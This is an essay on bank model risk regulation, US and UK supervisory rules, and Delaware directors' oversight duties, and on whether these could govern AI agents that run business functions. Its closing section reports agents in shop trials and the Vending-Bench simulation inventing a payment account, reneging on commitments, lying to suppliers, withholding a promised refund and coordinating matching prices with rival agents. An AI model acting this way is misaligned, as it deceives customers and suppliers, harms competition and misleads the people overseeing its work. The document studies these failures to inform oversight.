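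*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares banks' judgement using loans they share. Several US banks often share one large loan to a company, and each makes its own estimate of the chance that the company will default. The true chance is the same for all of them. Suppose three banks put it at 1.2%, 1.1% and 0.7%. The third may have spotted something about the company that the others missed, but if its estimates are lower than the others' on hundreds of shared loans, they are probably biased.

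Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of the chance of default, with differences as large as one percentage point across a bank's whole portfolio. By the paper's calculation, a difference of that size could raise the typical capital ratio of a loan portfolio by as much as a third, for example from 9% to 12%, without any new money from shareholders. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, so they seem to have been less informative as well as more optimistic.

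This comparison shows which banks' estimates are low relative to others, but not which estimates are right. If all the banks that shared a loan were too optimistic, the comparison would not reveal it. Behn, Haselmann and Vig avoid this problem in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022) by comparing estimates with actual defaults.

After 2007, German banks could use their own models to set capital for loans, but they introduced the models in stages, so the researchers could compare loans already under a bank's models with loans still under the older, simpler rules. Actual default rates for loans under the models were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had estimated, according to an earlier version of the paper. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans, that means 50 to 100 more defaults than forecast. Loans under the models also defaulted more often than those under the simpler rules,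 yet the banks held less capital against them.

The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk their capital models understated, so someone at the bank apparently knew that these loans were risky and priced them accordingly. A validator could look for such gaps, without having to understand either model, by comparing the risk estimate a bank gives its regulator with the one implied by the interest rate it charges the borrower.

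Together the studies make a strong case that estimates tend to drift in the direction that benefits whoever controls them. The studies cover different countries and types of risk and use different methods, and each has a weakness that at least one of the others does not share. Their findings can be explained without assuming fraud. A developer who tries ten reasonable versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest capital requirement will produce a biased estimate, even if she thinks every version is sound. A company outside banking could have the same problem if, for example, a sales director's bonus depends on an algorithm's forecast and her staff choose its settings.

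None of the studies compares banks that followed SR 11-7 with similar banks that did not, so they cannot show whether the guidance worked while it was in force. The German banks were never subject to it, and most of the years in the value-at-risk study came before it. Capital rules also give banks an unusually direct reward for low estimates of risk, so the bias is probably much smaller in a model that chooses which customers receive a newsletter.

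### What supervisors found when they checked

Supervisors have examined far more models than researchers have. The largest published exercise may be the European Central Bank's *Targeted Review of Internal Models*, which reported in 2021. Its inspectors conducted 200 investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,800 shortcomings, or about 29 per investigation. As a result, the banks had to increase the affected risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they need, by about 12%, or €275 billion.

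The inspectors found many faults in models that the banks' own validators had been responsible for checking for years. Independent review did change the models on a large scale, but the inspectors had legal power over the banks' capital, which internal validators lack. The review is therefore better evidence for challenge backed by authority than for validation in general. The count of faults also mixes minor and serious ones. The 12% increase shows that the estimates became more cautious, but data on later defaults would be needed to show that they became more accurate.

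The Federal Reserve's *Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies* (2013) describes how large US banks used models to plan their capital two years after the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, guidance it has since rescinded. The weaker banks could not identify all the models they used for this purpose, had not reviewed some of the important ones, and lacked independent validators able to criticise them. Other banks did much better. The guidance had therefore not produced uniform practice by then, but supervisors had a standard for comparing banks.

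Risk.net's benchmarking suggests that banks have made real progress since 2013 in validating models before first use, although the two sources cover different banks and ask different questions. It also found that banks handle breaches unevenly, which is consistent with the two failures above, where the main problems arose after somebody had noticed a breach.

The yearly self-assessments that British banks must make under *SS1/23* could in time show whether practice improves under a regime that still assigns duties to the board. But the banks write these assessments themselves and do not publish them, so outsiders cannot easily check a claim of improvement. A bank that looks harder for shortcomings may also report more of them than a careless one.

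The number of findings is hard to interpret at any bank. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, and the high number did reflect serious weaknesses. At another bank, a high number might mean that validators are doing their job. How long serious findings stay open is a more useful measure, because it is harder to improve by looking less carefully.

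### What compliance costs

Banks rarely publish what they spend on model risk management. The main costs are validators' salaries and the time developers spend answering their questions. A hypothetical bank with 400 models that spends an average of $50,000 a year on each would spend $20 million a year in total. A loss the size of JPMorgan's, about $6 billion, equals 300 years of that spending, so for a bank that could lose that much, the spending would be worthwhile if it prevented one such loss in that time. A bank with the same spending but at most $200 million at stake would need to prevent one $200 million loss every ten years.

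Delaying a model also costs money. If validation holds back the opaque small business score for six months, the bank forgoes $250,000, half the score's annual savings. That may be a reasonable price for finding out whether the score works in a recession, but delaying the newsletter selector for as long would bring the bank very little benefit.

Banks' complaints about cost are therefore more convincing for minor models than for important ones, and since April 2026 the agencies have let banks oversee minor models less strictly.

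### The missing comparison

Failures of model oversight are easier to see than the losses it prevents. When a validator rejects a bad credit-scoring model, the bank makes no loans with it, so nobody can count the defaults it would have caused, and nobody publishes a report about it. Readers who know only the famous failures will therefore think oversight performs worse than it does. Supporters can also overrate it by crediting the guidance for every year without a major failure.

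Serious model failures are too rare for counts before and after 2011 to settle whether the guidance reduces them. Suppose 40 large banks each have a 1 in 100 chance of a serious failure in any year. They can expect four failures over ten years, or two if the guidance halves the chance. But there would be two or fewer in about 24% of decades even if the guidance had no effect, and four or more in about 14% even if it halved the chance. Economic conditions also change between decades, which further weakens the comparison.

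No published study appears to compare similar banks with and without the guidance. One reason is that the Federal Reserve and the OCC applied it to all their banks at once in 2011, leaving no obvious comparison group.

The FDIC adopted the guidance only in 2017, however. For the six years before that, the guidance applied to a state-chartered bank with $5 billion in assets only if the bank had joined the Federal Reserve System. A researcher could compare how accurately members and nonmembers of that size forecast their loan losses, which happen every year and are much easier to study than collapses. The FDIC's examiners may have asked for similar practices before 2017, in which case the study would understate the effect of the guidance. Banks of that size also have fewer complex models than JPMorgan, so the results might not apply to the largest banks.

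The April 2026 changes offer another opportunity for research, since the agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Researchers could follow banks just above and just below that threshold. They would have to find out what each bank does, because a smaller bank may keep its old validation group and a larger one may cut it back. The results would take years and would not cover generative AI or agents.

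## What enforces a board's duties, in banks and in other companies

SR 11-7, rescinded in April 2026, was only guidance. Banks still organised their model controls around it for fifteen years, largely because examiners had several ways to make a bank change its practices.

### How examiners gave guidance its force

At each of the largest banks, a team of resident examiners works on that bank all year. They can ask for any validation report and question the person who wrote it. If they learn that the bank has used its opaque small business score for two years without validating it, they could record this as a matter requiring attention (MRA), a private finding of a problem that the bank must correct. The OCC and FDIC's joint rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), describes MRAs as concerns serious enough to go to the board. The directors must then make sure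 the bank fixes the problem, and the examiners later check that it has.

Correcting an MRA can be expensive. The OCC notes that some banks hire consultants, at up to $1,200 an hour, and may also need new staff or systems. The American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, says that MRAs are informal but "often operate as de facto mandates". A bank could appeal against one, but it would probably meet the same examiners the next year.

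Examiners also rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall rating on the same scale. The public never sees these ratings. Poor control of models could lower the rating for management, and a bank with poor ratings may pay more for deposit insurance and have trouble getting permission to buy another bank.

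If a bank engaged in an "unsafe or unsound practice", its regulator could order it to stop, fine it or, as a last resort, end its deposit insurance. In 2013, after trading losses at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, the OCC ordered the bank to improve its model risk management, among other controls, and later fined it $300 million.

The guidance had only an indirect legal role in enforcement. In 2021 the agencies wrote into their own rules that examiners would not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, though they could cite guidance as an example of prudent conduct. From then on, an examiner could not object that a bank had broken SR 11-7, which was still in force. She could still object that lending with an untested model was imprudent and cite SR 11-7 to show what prudent banks did, so the change would probably have given few directors much reassurance.

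### What the agencies changed in 2026

The agencies promise not to criticise banks for departing from SR 26-2, but in a footnote to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), they say that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. Given the 2021 rules, the promise probably changed bankers' confidence more than their legal position. The footnote matters more, because the OCC and the FDIC redefined unsafe or unsound practice four months later.

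Congress gave regulators the power to stop such practices in 1966 without defining them. Some courts have used a description from that year's hearings, which covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. The new definition requires harm to be likely. It took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The joint rule leaves examiners with three levels of response:

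| | Observation | MRA | Unsafe or unsound practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Any weakness below the standard for an MRA | Contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation | The same |
| Harm to the bank's finances | None needed | Material, and reasonably to be expected in foreseeable conditions | Material and likely |
| Other grounds | None needed | An actual violation of banking law | None (a violation is a separate ground for an order) |
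| What follows | The bank may ignore it, and need not tell its board | The board sees it and the bank must correct it | Possible orders and fines |

Imprudent conduct that has already caused material harm also meets the test for an MRA or an unsafe or unsound practice. The rule covers a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund as well.

Suppose the bank with the unvalidated small business score has $3 billion of capital. If the score underestimates losses by $10 million, the shortfall is 0.3% of capital, and an examiner would have difficulty calling it material. If the mortgage loss forecast is 1% on $20 billion of loans and actual losses are 2%, the shortfall is $200 million, or 6.7% of capital, which probably is material. The agencies declined to set a percentage for materiality, and they lower the threshold for larger and riskier banks.

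At most banks, then, examiners would probably treat the missing validation of the score as an observation. They are not allowed to turn an observation into an MRA merely because the bank has ignored it for years, or to track whether the bank acts on it. They can still consider the underlying facts when they rate the bank, but in May 2026 the agencies proposed to tie ratings, too, more closely to material financial condition.

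The new standard may make it harder for examiners to issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) about an opaque model. They must base an MRA on "objective facts and sound reasoning", and the agencies say that speculative concerns should not support one. Evidence that a credit score forecasts half the true default rate is an objective fact, but the objection that nobody at the bank understands the model may count only as a speculative concern. A manager can dismiss an internal validator's objection on the same grounds, but the examiner was supposed to be able to overrule that manager.

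Harm to customers can justify a matter requiring attention (MRA) only if it also threatens the bank's finances or breaks the law. For example, a bank might be violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if an opaque score produced inaccurate reasons for refusing loans. But the OCC and the FDIC do not issue MRAs for violations of federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because Congress gave that work to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

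Critics of the rule told the agencies that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their supervisory experience. They argue that examiners could have used the new standard against Silicon Valley Bank, since a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. That argument is fair for the bank's bonds but less convincing for the weakness supervisors had noticed in 2020, a risk function without authority or resources. An examiner would have found it hard at the time to connect that weakness to a material loss.

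The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs and to save banks more than $100 million a year. It acknowledges that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks, but thinks this unlikely. Sanneh's *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (2026) interprets the rule as giving banks more of the responsibility for managing risk. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, And Enforcement Framework* (2026) adds that the OCC published its manual on MRAs for the first time, so directors can now read how examiners are meant to decide. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

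### The heightened standards for large banks

Directors of large national banks have also had enforceable duties since 2014, when the OCC adopted its heightened standards, guidelines on risk governance for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They set minimum standards for a bank's risk framework and for the board that oversees it (OCC, 2025). A covered bank must have a written risk appetite statement, which the board or its risk committee approves each year. Directors may rely on reports from independent risk staff and internal auditors when they question or oppose what managers want to do.

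These standards do not specifically address model risk, but a bank that followed them would have to include its important models in the framework. They also have more legal force than SR 11-7 had before its rescission, because the OCC issued them under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. If a bank falls short, the OCC can demand a plan to correct the problem and then enforce that plan with an order. Boards of the largest national banks therefore still had more general duties after the model risk guidance dropped its board duties in April 2026.

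Those duties may end at most of the banks they now cover. In December 2025 the OCC proposed to raise the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of organisations covered from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*. The OCC cited the "extreme prescriptiveness" of its own guidelines and their burden on banks. It could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that was highly complex or unusually risky.

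The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest banks, wants the OCC to go further and rescind the standards completely. Its *OCC Guidelines for Establishing Heightened Standards for Certain Large Insured National Banks* (2026) argues, in effect, that if the standards are too prescriptive for a bank with $600 billion in assets, they are also too prescriptive for one with $800 billion. The Forum objects that they dictate what the full board must approve and how often, much as critics of SR 11-7, since rescinded, called that guidance too prescriptive. It also objects to section 39, under which a bank could face enforcement for lacking a procedure unrelated to material financial risk.

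The OCC can answer the objection about size, because the failure of a very large bank does far more damage to everyone else than the failure of a smaller one. The feature of section 39 that the Forum dislikes is what makes it useful for governing models, because weak governance usually appears in procedures long before it causes losses. As a fallback, the Forum asked the OCC to turn anything it kept into non-binding guidance. Under the August rule, a bank that departed from such guidance would often receive no more than an observation.

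The Forum also assured the OCC that its members would still be subject to many other expectations, including the 2011 model risk guidance. The agencies rescinded that guidance less than seven weeks later.

The OCC does not appear to have decided, as its list of bulletins, which runs to 13 November, shows no final rule on the heightened standards (OCC, 2026). In March it rescinded a companion set of guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from severe stress. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency, said that prescriptive planning distracted banks "from the real work of running a safe and sound institution" (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks*, 2026). He might well say the same of the heightened standards, though the OCC proposed to keep those for the largest banks.

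### Named managers in Britain

British regulators put more of the pressure on individuals. A bank that applies *SS1/23* names a senior manager who is responsible for its model risk framework. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, a regulator can penalise such a manager if the bank broke a regulatory requirement in her area and she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. She could face a fine, public censure or a ban from the industry. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

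*SS1/23* sets out expectations rather than rules. To prove its case, the regulator would therefore have to show that the bank broke a rule, such as the general requirement to have effective risk management.

In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure that the bank's main supplier was ready. He had to obtain good evidence that the software would work, though he didn't have to write it or understand all of it. A manager responsible for an opaque model is in much the same position. Because she could be penalized herself, she has a reason to ask for evidence before the model goes into use. She also has a reason to collect paperwork that will look good later, and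 British regulators have brought few cases that show how they would distinguish such paperwork from good evidence.

American regulators can fine and ban individuals too. The OCC and the FDIC left individuals out of their new definition because one person's misconduct will rarely do material harm to a large bank. If the definition covered individuals, a careless banker could escape any penalty and move to a smaller bank. But US banks do not have to tell their regulator in advance who is responsible for model risk, so investigators may have to work that out after something has gone wrong.

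### The oversight duty in Delaware

A retailer that lets an algorithm set its prices has no resident examiner and receives no supervisory rating or notices of matters requiring attention (MRAs). If its directors fail to oversee the algorithm, shareholders are the most likely to act, by suing the directors on the company's behalf. About two-thirds of the 500 largest US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware courts have largely shaped directors' duties.

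The modern duty comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company that paid around $250 million for illegally paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders claimed that the directors should have prevented the payments. In approving a settlement, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing important information to them. Only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable. He thought such a claim was possibly the hardest in corporate law for a shareholder to win.

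In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach and held that directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had not worked.

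The court also treated such failures as bad faith, and therefore as breaches of the duty of loyalty. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but it does not let them excuse bad faith.

For years, shareholders almost always lost these cases at an early stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave them more hope. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received test results showing the contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no procedure for hearing about it. The company argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough for a risk so central to the business, and let the case proceed. The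 parties later settled for $60 million.

Courts treat poor business results differently. In 2009 Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors, who had failed to see how much the bank could lose on subprime mortgages. The court did not want to punish directors for taking a business risk that turned out badly. The table applies these cases to a retailer's pricing algorithm.

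| What happened | Directors' risk of liability |
|---|---|
| The algorithm illegally fixed prices with competitors, and the board had no way to hear about such problems | Real, if competition law is central to the business (*Marchand*) |
| Lawyers warned the board about the price-fixing, and it did nothing | Real (the second part of *Stone*) |
| The board received regular reports on legal compliance, but they missed the price-fixing | Low (the outcome in *Stone*) |
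| The algorithm lawfully set prices too low and lost $200 million | Low (*Citigroup*) |

Delaware courts demand much less of boards than bank regulators did in 2011. A court looks for a good-faith effort to have a reporting system, and will not ask whether independent staff back-tested the algorithm. A quarterly count of overdue validations would probably satisfy it, even if nobody had recorded which tests the validators could not carry out.

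Shareholders also have to find evidence before the court will let the case proceed. They usually start by inspecting company records, but in 2025 Delaware narrowed their right to do so, mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Directors who discuss an algorithm and record the discussion are therefore much safer than those who don't, even if the discussion was poor.

### Relying on officers, experts and machines

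Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information, opinions or reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects good-faith reliance on any "other person", such as a lawyer or a banker, if the directors reasonably believe that the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the person was chosen with reasonable care.

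No Delaware court appears to have decided whether section 141(e) would protect directors who follow an AI system's recommendation to, say, close three factories. The obvious objection to protecting them is that software is not a person. The requirements also assume an adviser with a professional reputation, whom the directors can question and who may have to defend the advice in court. An AI system can answer their questions, but as the experiments on written reasoning showed, its answers may leave out what influenced the recommendation.

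One reply is that a company's records may be electronic, so output that a system stores in the company's database might count as a record. This argument works quite well for last month's sales figures but less well for advice about factories. A better reply, though it has a limit, is that an officer can present the recommendation as part of her own report, and directors may rely on officers.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company after a 20-minute talk by their chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they could not rely on his talk as a report, because he was largely uninformed about the agreement he was describing. An officer who passes on an AI recommendation that she cannot explain is open to a similar objection, because she knows little about whether the recommendation is sound.

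Validation could partly solve this problem. If an independent employee has tested the system on past decisions and reports how often it was right, the directors are relying on a person for information within her competence. They can also show that the company chose the system with care. But this protection would extend only to what her findings cover. If she had tested only the system's sales forecasts, for example, she could not vouch for its advice on closing factories.

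Directors risk less than this argument may suggest. If a company has excused its directors from damages for carelessness, they would not have to pay for relying on AI foolishly but honestly, even without section 141(e). A shareholder would have to show something closer to bad faith, perhaps that the directors kept following the system after learning it was unreliable.

### Auditors, insurers and investors

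Outside auditors come closest to examiners in the way they work. They visit every year, test controls and report to the board's audit committee. At larger listed companies, US law also requires them to give an opinion on the controls behind the accounts. They may therefore test an algorithm that values a retailer's stock, but they have no reason to test one that chooses its employees unless it affects the accounts. The company also pays them, and they cannot order it to change anything. (They can refuse to approve its accounts, which is a serious threat but one that only suits accounting problems.)

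Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to have the tools independently audited for bias and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked for these summaries at 391 employers and found 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because some may not have used such tools and the law lets employers judge for themselves whether a tool is covered. An examiner with access to the employers' records could have determined which ones were violating it.

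Insurers have money at stake because they often pay when directors settle a lawsuit. An insurer could charge less to a company that validates its algorithms, or refuse to cover one that does not. In interviews for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Baker and Griffith found that insurers considered governance when they set prices but did little to monitor companies afterwards. Some insurers have offered policies that exclude claims arising from AI. An exclusion may make directors more careful, but it also removes the insurer's reason to check how the company uses AI.

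Investors can vote against directors or sell their shares, but they know little about how a company controls its algorithms. An investor with small holdings in hundreds of companies gains little by studying the algorithms of one. In 2024 Apple's shareholders rejected a proposal that the company report on its use of AI, although it won 37.5% of the votes, a high share for a proposal that managers opposed. Investors respond well once a company has suffered losses, but that is usually late.

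Two measures of 2026 borrow more directly from banking. Illinois SB 315 will require large AI developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. A White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at the companies that signed it. The accord is voluntary, so no regulator can enforce it, but it could have some indirect legal effect. If a company incorporated in Delaware sets up a committee to receive reports on the dangers of its AI, directors who consciously ignore a report of illegal conduct will have a harder time defending themselves.

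SB 315 and the accord apply to AI developers, not to companies managed by AI. A furniture maker that lets an agent choose its suppliers falls outside both. An audit of the developer would not cover the instructions, permissions and spending limits that the furniture maker gave its agent.

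## Whether the approach could govern AI systems that run management functions

If a furniture maker lets an AI agent choose its suppliers, its directors have to work out their own way of overseeing the agent. Bank model risk management is probably the most developed method they could copy, but people who know it well disagree about whether it suits AI that acts on its own.

### The case for copying the banks and the case against

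Patrick Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely, even though federal guidance did not set rules for it. Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, returned to the University of Pennsylvania in 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Ex-Philly Fed chair is back at Wharton*, 2026).

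In *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need close supervision"), Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes proposes extending bank supervision to AI developers. He wants resident supervisors with the power to make a developer fix a problem. He admits that bank supervisors have sometimes spotted a danger and failed to act on it.

Harker and Hughes both have outside examiners in mind. A furniture company has none, so its directors could copy only what a bank does internally. The most general argument for doing so comes from *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, which treats model risk management as a discipline for any organisation that delegates important decisions to a model and bears the consequences of its errors. On that description, a company whose agent buys bad timber has the same reasons as a bank to want a register, independent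 tests and somebody who can stop the agent.

Krishan Sharma, who leads model risk work at Citigroup, wrote *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) two months before regulators rescinded SR 11-7. He argued that the guidance's principles of governance, independent validation and effective challenge were still sound, and that only the systems they applied to had changed. He wanted regulators to add continuous monitoring and clearer standards for explanations, and to pay attention to banks' dependence on a few AI suppliers.

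The sharpest opposing case comes from Roval AI, which sells software for governing agents and so gains if banks think their old methods are inadequate. Its *SR 26-2 lands* points out that the guidance assumes a model that produces a number, which a person then reads and acts on. An agent may use fifteen software tools and write to two databases to produce one result. Showing that an estimate is accurate does not show that an action was authorised, reversible, or within bounds.

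The Federal Reserve has become more doubtful that model risk guidance suits AI. In January 2024 Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, said that banks using newer AI had to meet model risk expectations whatever they called the technique (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators say banks responsible for ensuring AI complies with law*, 2024). In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), his successor, Michelle Bowman, said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that fast-changing technologies may need a different approach.

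These positions overlap. Roval AI accepts that four practices carry over to agents: reviewing a system's design, comparing its results with expectations, monitoring it and assigning responsibility for it. Sharma accepts that an agent's behaviour may change between periodic reviews even if nobody redevelops it. Opinion outside banking is similarly split. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, 69% of an invited panel of experts agreed that holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches. A quarter disagreed, warning that "AI exceptionalism" could distract from holding people accountable.

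A board would find it more useful to judge the approach separately for each job it wants to delegate, because mistakes become visible much sooner in some jobs than in others.

### Five jobs at an invented company

A hypothetical furniture company has 60 shops, 4,000 products and sales of $500 million a year. The goods cost $300 million, which leaves a gross profit of $200 million. AI systems set its prices, buy its supplies, screen job applicants, manage its cash and propose acquisitions. The board asks for a register, independent tests and a quarterly report, as a bank's board might have done under the rescinded SR 11-7.

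| Job | What the company registers | Main test | What the board sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing cash | Accounts, transfer limits, minimum balance | Daily forecasts against actual balances | Forecast misses; lowest balance |
| Setting prices | Lowest and highest price for each product; largest daily change | Shops with AI prices against shops without | Difference in profit; prices outside the limits |
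| Buying supplies | Approved suppliers, spending limits | Staff get their own quotes for a sample of orders | Overpayment; share of spending with the largest supplier |
| Screening applicants | Jobs covered, criteria, who makes the final choice | Pass rates by group; results for a random sample of rejected applicants | Gaps between groups; quality of the people hired |
| Proposing acquisitions | Data sources; authority to propose only | Checks on the facts in each proposal | Every proposal, with the staff's corrections |

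Many financial institutions struggle to describe in consistent terms which AI agents they use, what those agents may do and what controls contain them, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). A company outside finance that has never kept a model inventory would probably do worse.

Cash forecasting fits the approach best. Each evening the system calculates an amount that the next day's bank balance should exceed on 99 days in 100. Value-at-risk is the same kind of forecast, so the Basel zones would work as a rough guide. Forecasts 13 weeks ahead are much harder to check. The system may make one every day, but consecutive forecasts cover almost the same period, so a year contains only about four separate results. The back-test also checks only the forecasts, so a system that can move money could forecast the balance perfectly and still pay the wrong account.

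Pricing suits this approach well because the company can run an experiment. It randomly picks 30 of its 60 shops to use the system's prices, and the other 30 keep the old method. If profit growth in a quarter typically varies between shops by 5 percentage points, the gap between the two groups will typically vary by about 1.3 points through luck alone. A test that a worthless system passes 5% of the time would then detect a real gain of 3.2 points in about 80% of quarters. The comparison is less reliable if customers travel to whichever shop is cheaper.

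However, a system can raise profit by fixing prices with competitors, which would improve its test result. A lawyer therefore needs to review, separately from the experiment, what information the system uses and whom it communicates with.

The buying system places 30,000 orders a year, so staff can collect their own quotes for a random 300 of them. If the system paid 2% too much on average in that sample, the company is wasting about $6 million a year. Dependence on one supplier is harder to detect. If the system moved most timber orders to the cheapest sawmill, every quarterly figure except the largest supplier's share would improve until the sawmill closed. Directors can limit that share.

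The approach suits the screening of job applicants less well, because the company never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. If a system passes 2,000 of 20,000 applicants to managers, the company could check it by adding 200 randomly chosen rejected applicants without telling the managers which are which. If managers hire 20% of the recommended applicants and 10% of the randomly chosen ones, the system is probably finding better candidates, at least in the managers' opinion. This test requires 200 extra interviews, and evidence about performance in the job takes another year or more.

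Differences in pass rates between groups show up sooner. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the system passes 1,200 men and 800 women, the women's pass rate is two-thirds of the men's. US guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. The harm falls mainly on applicants, so a company that ranked its systems only by financial consequences might rank this one too low.

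Testing each system separately would not show what they do together. A price cut on sofas might raise sales enough for the buying system to order $12 million of extra stock, which the company must pay for two months before selling it. If the company has $20 million in cash and a $10 million minimum, its balance would fall to $8 million even though both systems stayed within their own limits. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that people generally cannot list an agent's dangerous scenarios in advance. A limit on the company's total spending commitments would have prevented this one even if nobody had foreseen it.

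### Why four acquisitions a year are too few

The company can count an acquisition as a success if, five years later, it has earned more than the money would have earned elsewhere. Assume that a system with no skill succeeds half the time and a useful one succeeds 60% of the time. The directors want a test that a system with no skill passes only 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test) and a useful one passes 80% of the time (80% power). The number of decisions they need is:

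*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The system would pass if about 87 of the 153 acquisitions succeeded. At four acquisitions a year, the company would need about 38 years to make them all, and another five years to learn the outcome of the last one.

A shorter trial provides very little evidence. After five years and 20 acquisitions, a useful system would average 12 successes, but a system with no skill would reach 12 or more about 25% of the time. The 5% standard requires 15 successes, which the useful system would achieve only about 13% of the time. There is no good reason to expect a system to be right 80% of the time, but if one were, about 16 decisions, or four years, would be enough to show its skill.

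The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent and that the system stays the same. Four furniture chains bought during one housing boom may all do well because of the boom, and over 38 years the supplier will have replaced the language model many times.

Testing the forecasts inside each proposal, such as the target's sales next year or the cost of merging two warehouses, is a worthwhile way to get more data. But forecasts about one company tend to go wrong together. If 20 of them have an average error correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 1.9 independent forecasts, by the formula used earlier for AI judges.

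Directors approve a human chief executive's acquisitions without testing her this way, because they can judge each deal on its merits, know her record, and expect her to lose pay or her job if the deal goes badly. The bank method adds little to that process, because there is almost nothing to back-test. A board can still use it to limit the AI system to making proposals and to have independent staff check the facts, but the directors then have to judge the acquisition themselves, much as they would if an investment bank had suggested it.

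### Shops that AI has run

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

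The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks it could have bought for $15. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. After an employee questioned this, the agent said it would end the discounts but resumed them within days. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account it had invented.

A simple version of the bank method would have caught most of these problems. A weekly list of products priced below cost would have included the metal cubes, and payment software that accepted only one account number would have blocked payments to the invented account.

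*Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a shop run by newer Claude models with better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. The shop began to make money. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the AI chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thought the business may have improved despite its chief executive, and gave more credit to a procedure that made the shop agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

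Both agents also favoured a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months ahead, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. The AI supervisor had not caught the mistake. This is consistent with the idea that models tend to share errors, though a single example is weak evidence.

Journalists at The Wall Street Journal had an AI agent run a similar shop in their newsroom in late 2025 and tried hard to make it fail. They persuaded the agent to give away stock, including a PlayStation. After Andon Labs added an AI chief executive, a reporter forged documents showing that the company's board had suspended the chief executive's authority, and both agents accepted them. The shop lost more than $1,000.

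Andon Labs' *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which an AI model runs a vending business for a year, starting with $500 and instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise the final balance. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, well ahead of earlier models. A board that saw only the final balance would have seen a strong result and missed that the model also promised a customer a refund it never sent, lied to suppliers and, in a version with rival agents, arranged for them all to charge matching prices.

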